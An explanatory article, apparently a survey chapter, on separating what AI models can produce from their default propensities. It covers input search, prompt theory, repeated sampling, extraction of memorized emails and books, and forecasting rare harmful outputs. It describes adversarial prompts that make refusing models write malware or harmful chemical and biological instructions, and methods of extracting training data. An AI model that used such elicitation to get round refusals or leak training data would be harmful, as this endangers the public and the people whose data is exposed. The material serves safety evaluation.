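# Separating what an AI model can produce from what it tends to produce

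## What a model can produce and what it tends to produce

A generative model is a computer program that makes new text, images or other data resembling the examples its developers trained it on. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Anyone assessing a generative model needs to find out whether it can produce a given output at all, and how often it does so in ordinary use. The output might be a proof, a picture of a left-handed violinist or a working piece of malware.

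What a model can produce may be very different from what it tends to produce. A language model may refuse almost every request for malware, yet write it in full after an odd string of characters that no user would think to type. Researchers find such strings by input-space search, in which they keep the model's weights (the numbers set in training) fixed and vary the input until the model produces a chosen output. A successful search shows that the model can produce that output. To measure the model's default propensity, meaning how often it shows a behaviour on the inputs it ordinarily receives, researchers have to count its outputs on those ordinary inputs.

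### The model as a probability distribution

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, define a generative model as a family of probability distributions. Training adjusts the weights until the model's distribution approximates that of the real data, and users then draw samples from it. When a user provides an input $x$, such as a typed request, the samples come from a conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to every output $y$. The phrase "the model's answer" is therefore imprecise, because a prompt has many possible answers, a few of them likely and the great majority extremely unlikely.

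A language model generates text in tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. "Unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, so "able" might always enter the network as the same 4,096 numbers. From the embeddings, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so a request for a bedtime story might always produce a tale about a fox with seed 42 and one about a lighthouse with seed 43.

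A hard prompt is an input made of ordinary tokens, such as "Summarize this email" or a line of gibberish from an optimization program. A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors fed to the network where token embeddings would normally go. It might consist of ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and these vectors don't match any token's embedding.

Image generators usually take in much of their randomness at the start, as a latent vector, which is a list of numbers, normally random noise, that the generator turns into a picture. Given the prompt "a red bicycle", seeds 42 and 43 produce different vectors and therefore different bicycles. As Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, a user who would love the bicycle from seed 43 has no way of knowing to ask for that seed.

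### The two questions in formal terms

Let $B$ be the set of outputs that count as showing a given behaviour, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that one output sampled for the query $x$ falls in $B$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls $q(x)$ the elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many outputs for the same query and taking the fraction that show the behaviour. For example, 3 outputs in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.003.

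The capability question is whether some permitted input makes that chance high enough:

$$\max_{x \in X} q(x) \ge \tau$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs the searcher may try, and $\tau$ is the reliability the searcher demands. A model's producible set is the set of outputs it can give for a particular $X$ and $\tau$. Vafa and colleagues use "producible set" for everything a model can generate. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows a similar concept from control theory, the reachable set, which contains every output that some input can steer the model to from a given starting text.

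Default propensity is an average over the inputs that arrive in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[q(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\, q(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of ordinary traffic that consists of input $x$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the special case in which the model gives exactly one output per input. Each $q(x)$ is then 0 or 1, and the average is simply the share of inputs that set the behaviour off.

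One question concerns the maximum of $q$ and the other its weighted mean. If $X$ includes the ordinary inputs, the mean cannot exceed the maximum, but the two are otherwise unrelated. For example, an input with $q(x) = 0.9$ adds nothing to the mean if nobody sends it.

The formula also shows that a propensity figure means little without a stated $D$. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts from the token embeddings of different models and measured how often the model under test produced 20,000 tokens or more. With the same weights throughout, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B did so on about 55% of prompts built from its own embeddings and about 0.9% of prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading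 them as rates in real use. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat capabilities as well as propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass, and hold that a tester has to map these dispositions across many conditions.

### Why "can" needs a budget

Given unlimited attempts, a language model can produce any string of tokens, so asking whether it can produce a particular one is uninformative. The model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token string has a non-zero probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes.

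A model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,256, the size used in Meta's Llama 3, has a probability of $(1/128{,}256)^{100}$, or about 1 in $10^{511}$, of producing a particular string of 100 tokens. A machine drawing a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{27}$ draws. The string is still "possible", as is every other finite string, including the malware and the proof. In this sense, even a model that picks tokens at random has every capability that a text could display.

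The argument assumes that the program samples from the full distribution, which many programs do not. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has a single continuation. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) observe in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that non-zero probability then no longer guarantees that some input produces a given output. A budget is still necessary because the search must now cover different prompts instead of repeated samples, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token prompts, too many to try them all.

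A budget can limit the length of the prompt or the number of draws, among other things. Bhargava and colleagues study what is reachable with a prompt of at most $k$ tokens. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of how training on checkable problems changes a model, limits the number of draws. It counts a problem as out of reach if the untrained model's chance of at least one correct answer in 256 draws is 40% or less, which means a success rate of roughly 1 in 500 per draw or lower. Which problems count as out of reach therefore depends on the budget. A problem that the model solves once in 700 draws is out of reach at 256 draws, but at 512 the chance of at least one correct answer is above 50%. The study treats its thresholds as working conventions.

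If a model gets credit for every problem it solves at least once in many draws, lucky guesses can be mistaken for ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems on which a model got every answer right at least once, given 8,192 draws per problem. The correct answers took only 30 different values, so a program guessing at random among them would hit the right one within 100 draws about 97% of the time. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of a model's answers to a problem that are correct, and crediting the model only when that fraction is above a stated threshold. This threshold is $\tau$ in the formula above, and a capability claim that omits either $\tau$ or how much search was used is hard to interpret.

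### How far a search departs from normal use

Searches over inputs differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use of a model. Trying new seeds is the closest. The searcher keeps the same prompt and resamples, as a user does by pressing "regenerate", but more often and with a particular result in mind.

A search over text goes further from ordinary use. It may find a polite rephrasing or a string of fragments that no person would write. Anyone can paste either one into a chat window, so publishing a single string can quickly give a laboratory finding practical consequences.

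Input vectors are even further from ordinary use. A soft prompt can put any list of numbers in each position, while a hard prompt is limited to the vocabulary's embeddings. Someone who has downloaded the weights can submit a soft prompt, but a visitor to a chat website can't. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for many common network designs, some input vector exists for any output vector, but they note that their theorems assume direct control of the embeddings and do not carry over to typed prompts. The step is more gradual with image generators. Each seed already picks out a latent vector, and a search that adjusts the vector directly can start from an ordinary draw and move towards vectors that the random generator would practically never supply.

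Every hard prompt (typed text) is also a sequence of vectors, so soft prompts, which can be any sequence of vectors, can produce every output from a language model that text can. They can also produce some outputs that text can't, so getting an output with a soft prompt doesn't show that a typed prompt could produce it.

Changing the weights goes further than any of these methods. Bhargava and colleagues distinguish "input optimization" from "model optimization", which includes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. If a behaviour appears after fine-tuning, the original model may already have been able to produce it, or the extra training may have added it. Input search is attractive because it avoids some of this ambiguity. Some remains because researchers usually learn soft prompts with the same gradient methods that they use for fine-tuning, and a long soft prompt can hold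 a good deal of information of its own.

### What success and failure prove

A single input that brings out a behaviour is enough to show that the model can produce it with that kind of input, provided the behaviour appears again at the stated rate when somebody reruns the input. This holds however strange the input looks or however lucky the search was. Bhargava and colleagues treat the outputs a search finds as a lower bound on the reachable set, which may well contain more.

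Where the content came from is another matter. A user who types "repeat after me" followed by a recipe gets the recipe back, and has learned nothing about the model's chemistry. Jiang and Haghtalab raise this about language models generally: to aim at an exact text, the searcher must already have the text, so a search of that kind cannot extract a secret that the searcher lacks. They are more worried about robots, since a person may know precisely which path a drone should fly to do damage and need only an input that makes the drone fly it. (A searcher can also aim at an opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and leave the model to fill in the rest. That does yield new content.)

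A success also doesn't show how often a model fails. In automated red teaming, a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and shifts its search towards those that succeed. Eshra and colleagues note that this finds extreme failures but doesn't show how probable they are, because the prompts no longer follow a distribution fixed beforehand.

Failure is harder to read, since an empty-handed searcher may have faced an impossible task or may have searched badly. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, work out what one can conclude when the search consists of random sampling. Sort the outputs into $N$ categories and draw at least

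$$m = \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

independent samples. Then, with confidence $1-\delta$, the samples include every category whose probability is $p$ or more. For two categories, say toxic and non-toxic, and 95% confidence, 368 samples are enough to catch anything that happens at least 1% of the time. To catch what happens once in a million, the evaluator needs about 3.7 million.

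The guarantee covers only outputs above the threshold $p$, and only for inputs drawn from the distribution that the evaluator sampled. An attacker does not draw inputs from that distribution. Bhargava and colleagues found prompts of four tokens or fewer that turned some of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely one, so a low initial probability offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the input.

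A failed search therefore puts an upper bound on a risk only if the search was at least as strong as whatever it stands in for. Several million samples of ordinary traffic can reasonably represent several million ordinary queries, but not the efforts of a determined person with the weights on a private computer. Evaluators who use a search in place of human adversaries have to show that it does at least as well as those people would.

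### A worked example

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing working malware on an ordinary query and a 90% chance after one optimized prompt.

Over 100 million ordinary queries, the expected number of malware outputs is $10^8 \times 10^{-6} = 100$. A company needs this figure to decide whether the model is fit for general release and how much monitoring to pay for. A hundred working attack tools might be too many, even though a hundred rude replies would not be a concern.

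Before release, the company might test the model on a million ordinary queries. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

so the test comes back clean more than a third of the time. This figure informs the size of the test. Three million queries would raise the chance of detection to about 95%. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, meet the same arithmetic at OpenAI, where they have a new model answer real conversations from an earlier one. They concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of one million. On the formula above, it would turn up about one time in ten.

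The 0.9 probability matters for decisions about misuse, such as whether to filter inputs, whom to give access, and whether to publish the weights. Someone who has the optimized prompt will usually succeed on the first attempt, so the one-in-a-million rate doesn't hinder them.

Publicizing the prompt can raise the overall rate of malware outputs. If it spreads online until one query in 10,000 contains it, 100 million queries will include 10,000 such cases. These will yield about 9,000 malware outputs on top of the original hundred, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Wu and Hilton argue that rare failures matter partly because a shift in the inputs can make them common, especially if an adversary causes the shift.

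The average of one in a million can also arise in more than one way. Every ordinary query might carry exactly that risk, or one query in 900,000 might resemble the optimized prompt and carry a risk of 0.9 while all the others carry none. The expected count is 100 in both cases. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, which is closer to the second case. That case is easier for a developer to handle, because recognizing and blocking a single kind of query could remove most of the danger. If every query carried the same small risk, filtering the inputs would not help, and the developer would have to check the outputs or change the model.

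## What theory says a search over inputs can find

A prompt can raise the probability of an output from one in a million to 90% without changing the model's weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li et al., 2025) explains how this can happen by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. It also predicts that no prompt will get the model to perform certain tasks. Other theorists have studied how hard it is to find a good text prompt, and how much more a search can achieve when it uses vectors instead of text.

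### Prompts as evidence

Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining as practice on a large collection of tasks. A task here is any source of sequences with its own statistics, such as French recipes or records of chess games. During training the network sees sequences from one task after another, without labels, and its weights change so as to improve its predictions of the next token. The best possible predictor under these conditions is a weighted mixture of specialists, one for each task:

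$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)$ is the prediction of that task's specialist, and $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ is the specialist's weight, the probability that the text so far came from that task. The weight starts at the task's share of the training data and changes by Bayes' rule as text comes in. A prompt comes before the query, so it shifts the weights in advance.

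Suppose that one training sequence in a million came from a particular task, and that each token of a prompt is twice as likely under that task as under the rest of the data. Each token then doubles the odds that the prompt came from that task, so twenty tokens raise the probability from one in a million to about a half. Ordinary queries barely change it. A model that almost never shows a behaviour by default can therefore show it quite often after a short prompt.

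An optimal prompt exists when the target is a single task that had some weight in pretraining:

$$P^{\text{Target}}(\tau) = \delta(\tau = \tau^{*}) \quad \text{and} \quad P^{\text{Pre}}(\tau^{*}) > 0$$

The first expression puts all of the target's weight on one task $\tau^{*}$, and the second requires that pretraining gave this task a weight above zero. Enough typical text from the task will then move nearly all of the predictor's weight onto it.

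The guarantee fails if the target is a mixture of several tasks, because more evidence usually concentrates the weight on one of them. It also fails if the task is substantially new, because Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero. A coin with a bias that didn't come up in training isn't new in this sense if training covered the whole range of biases. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which tasks are new for the largest models, whose training tasks nobody can list. An evaluator therefore usually can't check whether the guarantee applies to such a model.

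Genewein and colleagues also describe exceptions. If pretraining involved only two coins, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two thirds, the predictor still gives weight to both after a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails. A universal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable source of data, can be prompted to match any such source, but the prompt may have to be very long.

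### The coin-flip experiments

Genewein and colleagues tested the account on coin flips, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions exactly. They trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips: a Transformer, the design behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. For each sequence, they drew the coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. With this training data, after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for the chance of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule.

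They then froze the weights and looked for the six-token prefix that best helped each network predict flips of a coin with a 20% chance of heads. The vocabulary had only two tokens, so they tried all $2^6 = 64$ possible text prefixes. They also used gradient descent to learn soft prompts of six vectors. On 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips, they measured how much each network's prediction error exceeded that of an oracle given the coin's true bias.

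The soft prompts brought both networks to optimal performance on this coin, but none of the 64 text prefixes did, because six flips are too few to establish the coin's bias. Under Laplace's rule, one head and five tails move the ideal prediction to 2/8, or 25%. The bias remains uncertain by about 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), so the prediction keeps changing with every new flip. Reducing the uncertainty to one point would take roughly 1,600 tokens. An optimal text prompt exists in theory, but it is far longer than the six-token limit.

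The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from either a coin with a 20% chance of heads or one with an 80% chance, with equal probability. After six heads and four tails, the best predictor for this mixture gives the 80% coin odds of 16 to 1 and puts the chance of another head at about 76%. Laplace's rule gives 58%. A prefix could close this gap only by eliminating every coin except these two. A prefix of mostly tails also eliminates the 80% coin, while a balanced prefix shifts the weight towards fair coins and away from both.

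No prefix of any kind reached the optimum on the mixture. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but even those with 25 vectors fell short. Full fine-tuning did reach the optimum, and on the Transformer so did LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices. A failed search over inputs, even one over vectors, therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would also fail.

The Bayesian theory strictly covers only sequences of real tokens, so it didn't guarantee that soft prompts would fail here. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts can make even an untrained Transformer predict fairly well, and they leave it to experiments to determine how much soft prompts can do.

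### The difficulty of finding a text prompt

Trying every prefix is easy with two tokens and hopeless with 32,000. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, ask whether a cleverer method could always determine if a suitable text prompt exists. They take a fixed transformer and a list of queries with required answers, and place the same prompt in front of every query. The prompt succeeds if it is short enough and the model then gives the required answers a high enough probability:

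$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(y_i \mid P \oplus x_i) \le \alpha, \qquad \text{len}(P) \le c\,\ell^{\,d}$$

Here $\pi(y_i \mid P \oplus x_i)$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ after the prompt $P$ and the query $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer. The constants $\alpha$, $c$ and $d$ set the required reliability and the permitted length.

Yu and colleagues prove that this question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP problem is NP-complete if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

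The proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a search for a prompt. The solver must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For each puzzle, Yu and colleagues build a small transformer with one token per variable. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the text. The required answer is a series of tokens, one per condition, and the transformer makes each token likely only if the prompt meets the corresponding condition. Any prompt that produces the full answer therefore solves the puzzle. The result holds even for a single query and answer, and finding the best prompt is at least as hard.

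NP-completeness describes the worst case over all transformers and tasks. The proof constructs a new transformer for each puzzle, so it doesn't show how hard the search is on any particular trained model. It also concerns methods that are guaranteed to find a suitable prompt whenever one exists, and a practical search doesn't need that guarantee. The four-token prompts that Bhargava and colleagues found show that searches on real models can succeed quickly. A failed search can also be conclusive if the space is small enough to search completely. After trying all 64 prefixes, Genewein and colleagues knew that no six-token text prompt was optimal for their coin.

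The theorem makes it very unlikely that anyone will find a quick test that certifies, for any model and task, that no suitable prompt exists. To give weight to a failed search, an evaluator therefore needs evidence about that model and search method, for example that the method finds prompts for similar outputs the model is known to be able to produce.

Theory gives some upper bounds on what prompts can reach. *When control meets large language models (2026)* describes bounds for self-attention, the component that uses information from other tokens to process each token. These bounds loosen in proportion to the number of tokens the searcher controls, so they rule out less as the prompt gets longer.

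### Prompts that are too short or too long

Some answers can't be reliably produced by any text prompt, however good the search, partly because there are far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are about $10^{45}$ ten-token prompts and about $10^{450}$ possible 100-token answers. For a given query, each prompt can give at most one answer a probability above one half, so ten-token prompts can make at most a tiny fraction of the 100-token answers that likely.

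Longer prompts don't remove the problem entirely. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of polynomial length. Their proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt grows. But a designer who knows the queries in advance and caps the length of the answers can build a transformer that has a prompt for producing each set of answers.

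These results concern exact strings, which evaluators rarely need. Many different programs would count as working malware, for example, and a search succeeds if it finds a prompt that produces any of them.

Yu and colleagues also show that a prompt's influence fades when the answer is much longer than the prompt, because later tokens depend mainly on the answer so far. For any model and any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is an answer length beyond which a short prompt changes the average log-probability per token by no more than $\epsilon$. However, a small change in this average can still greatly change the probability of the whole answer. A change of 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens multiplies that probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the theorem does little to rule out short adversarial prompts that make a long answer much more likely.

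Attention takes weighted averages over the tokens so far, so the query's share shrinks as the prompt grows. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, two queries with the same length and the same last token get nearly the same answer, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If $N$ such queries have $N$ different correct answers, the average loss cannot fall much below $\ln N$, the loss from guessing among the answers at random.

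The prompt length at which a model loses track of its query depends on the model. Attention weights grow exponentially with the network's internal scores, so a query token that scores 20 points above the others gets $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight of each of them. A model with that gap could keep track of its query through a prompt of many millions of tokens.

In a small test, Yu and colleagues compared three prompts on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The first was a one-line instruction to give a strict step-by-step proof, the second was a hint condensed from that problem's solution, and the third was a long prompt containing all 90 hints. The hints were about a tenth as long as the solutions. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt.

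| Model | No prompt | Short instruction | Hint for this problem | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The short instruction changed none of the totals, though it tended to delay the first mistake in the answer. The full set of hints helped less than the single relevant one, and in some failures the model applied a method from another problem's hint. Still, all four models did much better with 90 hints than with none, so the long prompt hadn't kept them from responding to the query. The gains are weak evidence of the models' unaided ability, because each hint contained the core idea of the solution.

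### Fitting a prompt to examples

A prompt may work on the examples used to find it and fail on others. With enough candidate prompts to choose from, some will fit any small set of examples by luck. Yu and colleagues bound the difference between a prompt's success rate on $N$ random examples and its success rate on the whole population of queries. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference for every prompt of up to $L$ tokens is at most

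$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $T$ is the size of the vocabulary. The number of examples therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that the worst case really does require this. With 100 examples and a vocabulary of 32,000, their construction allows a 49-token prompt that gets every example right and fails on more than 95% of the population.

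They summarize the result as a rule that the examples should outnumber the prompt's tokens, but the formula requires far more. For a 20-token prompt, it takes about 176,000 examples to guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. An evaluator can avoid this requirement by testing the finished prompt on a thousand fresh queries, which is enough to estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points. Without such a test, a prompt optimized on one harmful request shows only that the model can answer that request.

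### What soft prompts can do in theory

Many of the limits on text prompts don't apply to soft prompts, at least on transformers built to suit them. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove that a single transformer can approximate any function whose output changes at most a fixed number of times as fast as its input, given the right soft prompt for each function. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite list of functions, and then build a transformer that contains the entire list and uses the prompt to select one. Even for functions that turn two numbers into two numbers, each rounded to one decimal place, the list has $100^{100}$, or $10^{200}$, entries.

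There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a transformer. Wang and colleagues also prove that, given a single-layer transformer that meets some mild conditions, they can construct simple datasets that no soft prompt of any length will make it reproduce.

Other theorists have designed transformers that can memorize any finite dataset with the help of a soft prompt. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculate that one such construction, by Hu and colleagues, needs a prompt of size greater than $10^{10^{640}}$ to store two short input-output pairs. Meyer and colleagues also prove that, for any transformer, the number of pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length. If the vectors have a maximum size, that number also has a fixed limit, however long the prompt is.

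A newer result does away with the special design. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, consider a network with one attention layer and random weights that nobody has trained. They prove that, with probability 1, soft prompts can make it approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. Each vector in the prompt stores one example, consisting of a point $x_i$ and the function's value $y_i$ there. Given a new point $x$, the network outputs approximately

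$$\frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\right) y_i}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2\right)}$$

This is an average of the stored values in which nearby examples count for more, and $h$ sets how quickly an example's weight falls with distance. The network only computes this average, so everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

Under this scheme, halving the squared error for a function of ten variables can take about 64 times as many vectors. The vectors also have to grow in size, so the result is compatible with the ceiling that Meyer and colleagues found for vectors of limited size.

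Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that could not have been in its training data.

The amount of information in a prompt helps to show where an output came from. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry at most about 150 bits. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits per number, can hold about 655,000 bits, the size of 80 kilobytes of plain text. If a ten-token prompt leads a model to solve hundreds of new problems, the prompt is too short to contain the solutions, so nearly all of the skill must come from the weights. If ten learned vectors have the same effect, some of the skill may have come from the vectors.

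## Repeated sampling from unchanged prompts

A seed search on a language model sends the same prompt many times with different random seeds and keeps any answer that shows the behaviour being sought. Trying new seeds amounts to drawing independent answers from $p(y \mid x)$, the model's distribution over answers $y$ to the prompt $x$. The answers from seeds 42 and 43 are no more alike than those from seeds 42 and 9,000, so a searcher can't approach a good seed by small steps, as one can by adjusting the starting noise of an image generator.

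### The chance of at least one success

Let $p$ be the elicitation probability of the prompt. One draw misses with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

To make this chance at least $1-\delta$, the searcher needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws. A behaviour with $p = 0.01$ takes 299 draws for 95% confidence. For small $p$, the number is close to $3/p$. The average wait for the first success is shorter, at $1/p$ or 100 draws.

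For benchmarks with many problems, researchers report pass@k, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ draws. This average depends on how a model's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% at pass@1. At pass@64, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 10%.

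### Extracting memorized text

Memorized text is a convenient test case because the researcher knows exactly which output to look for. Developers usually split a passage from the training data in two, give the model the first part and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the second. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace this yes-or-no test with a probability. The chance that the model writes a particular continuation $z_1, \dots, z_j$ after the prefix $x$ is the product of the chances of its tokens:

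$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{j} P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Running the passage through the network once gives all these factors without any sampling. As a check, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

In one of their examples, greedy decoding fails to reproduce a 50-token continuation that Pythia 12B, an open research model, can produce by random sampling. The correct token was the model's top choice for the first 36 tokens but its second choice for the 37th, so greedy decoding picked a different token and drifted away from the original. Random sampling reproduces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so it takes about six draws on average to get it once, and 17 draws for a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

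Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose training data includes the Enron collection. Repeated sampling extracted 9.04% with enough draws. But greedy decoding can also overstate what a user will see. The share of emails that a user has at least a 50% chance of extracting by sampling reaches 1.3% only after more than 17 draws.

Given enough draws, a model might also produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 spam emails from a collection the model hadn't seen. With 500,000 draws, 0.3% of these had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The same formula works for any model that gives independent answers. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to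 right.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran the calculation on 200 books and 14 models. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of writing it after the 50 tokens before it. This threshold is more demanding than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. In a novel published after Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations reached a probability of even $10^{-15}$.

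The results varied widely between books. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel, passages with at least a 1% chance covered less than 0.4%. The average over random passages from the same collection of books was about 0.6%, which does not show this difference.

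Cooper and colleagues distinguish between whether a text is in the weights and the practical risk. If a user needs thousands of prompts to copy a passage once, the risk may be small. But the number of draws is a weak safeguard, because in later work members of the team could often get a nearly exact copy of a passage close to the 0.1% threshold in one attempt with deterministic decoding.

### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

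A developer may be able to test only 1,000 queries before releasing a model that will receive 100,000. Some of the untested queries will probably have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, estimates how high the largest of these probabilities will be.

They begin by measuring the elicitation probability of every test query. In most of their experiments, the behaviour was writing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, so they could calculate its probability from the token probabilities, as in the extraction studies. They then convert each probability into a score:

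$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. It is about −2.63 for $p = 10^{-6}$, −2.22 for $p = 10^{-4}$ and 0.37 for $p = 0.5$.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the test queries scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, this fraction is 1/1,000 for the top score, 2/1,000 for the second and so on. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction:

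$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is straight on this plot. They motivate this assumption by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but don't prove it.

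Finally, they extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is where $S = 1/n$, which gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The score rises from −2.626 to −2.220, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.405. Two more tenfold increases bring the score to about −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query. This is 170 times the probability for the worst query the developer could expect in a test of 1,000.

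The double logarithm keeps such forecasts below 100%. Extending a straight line through the ordinary logarithms of the same two probabilities would give 1% for the one-in-10,000 query, 100% for the one-in-100,000 query and an impossible 10,000% for the one-in-a-million query.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast would rise from 1.7% to 3.9%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but the forecast still depends on a few queries.

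Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 queries per substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their baseline was a log-normal model, a bell curve fitted to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

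The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the average error, to about 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 queries.

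The direction of the error also matters for a safety decision. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases and the baseline did so in 72%, so a developer relying on the baseline would usually have thought the model safer than it was.

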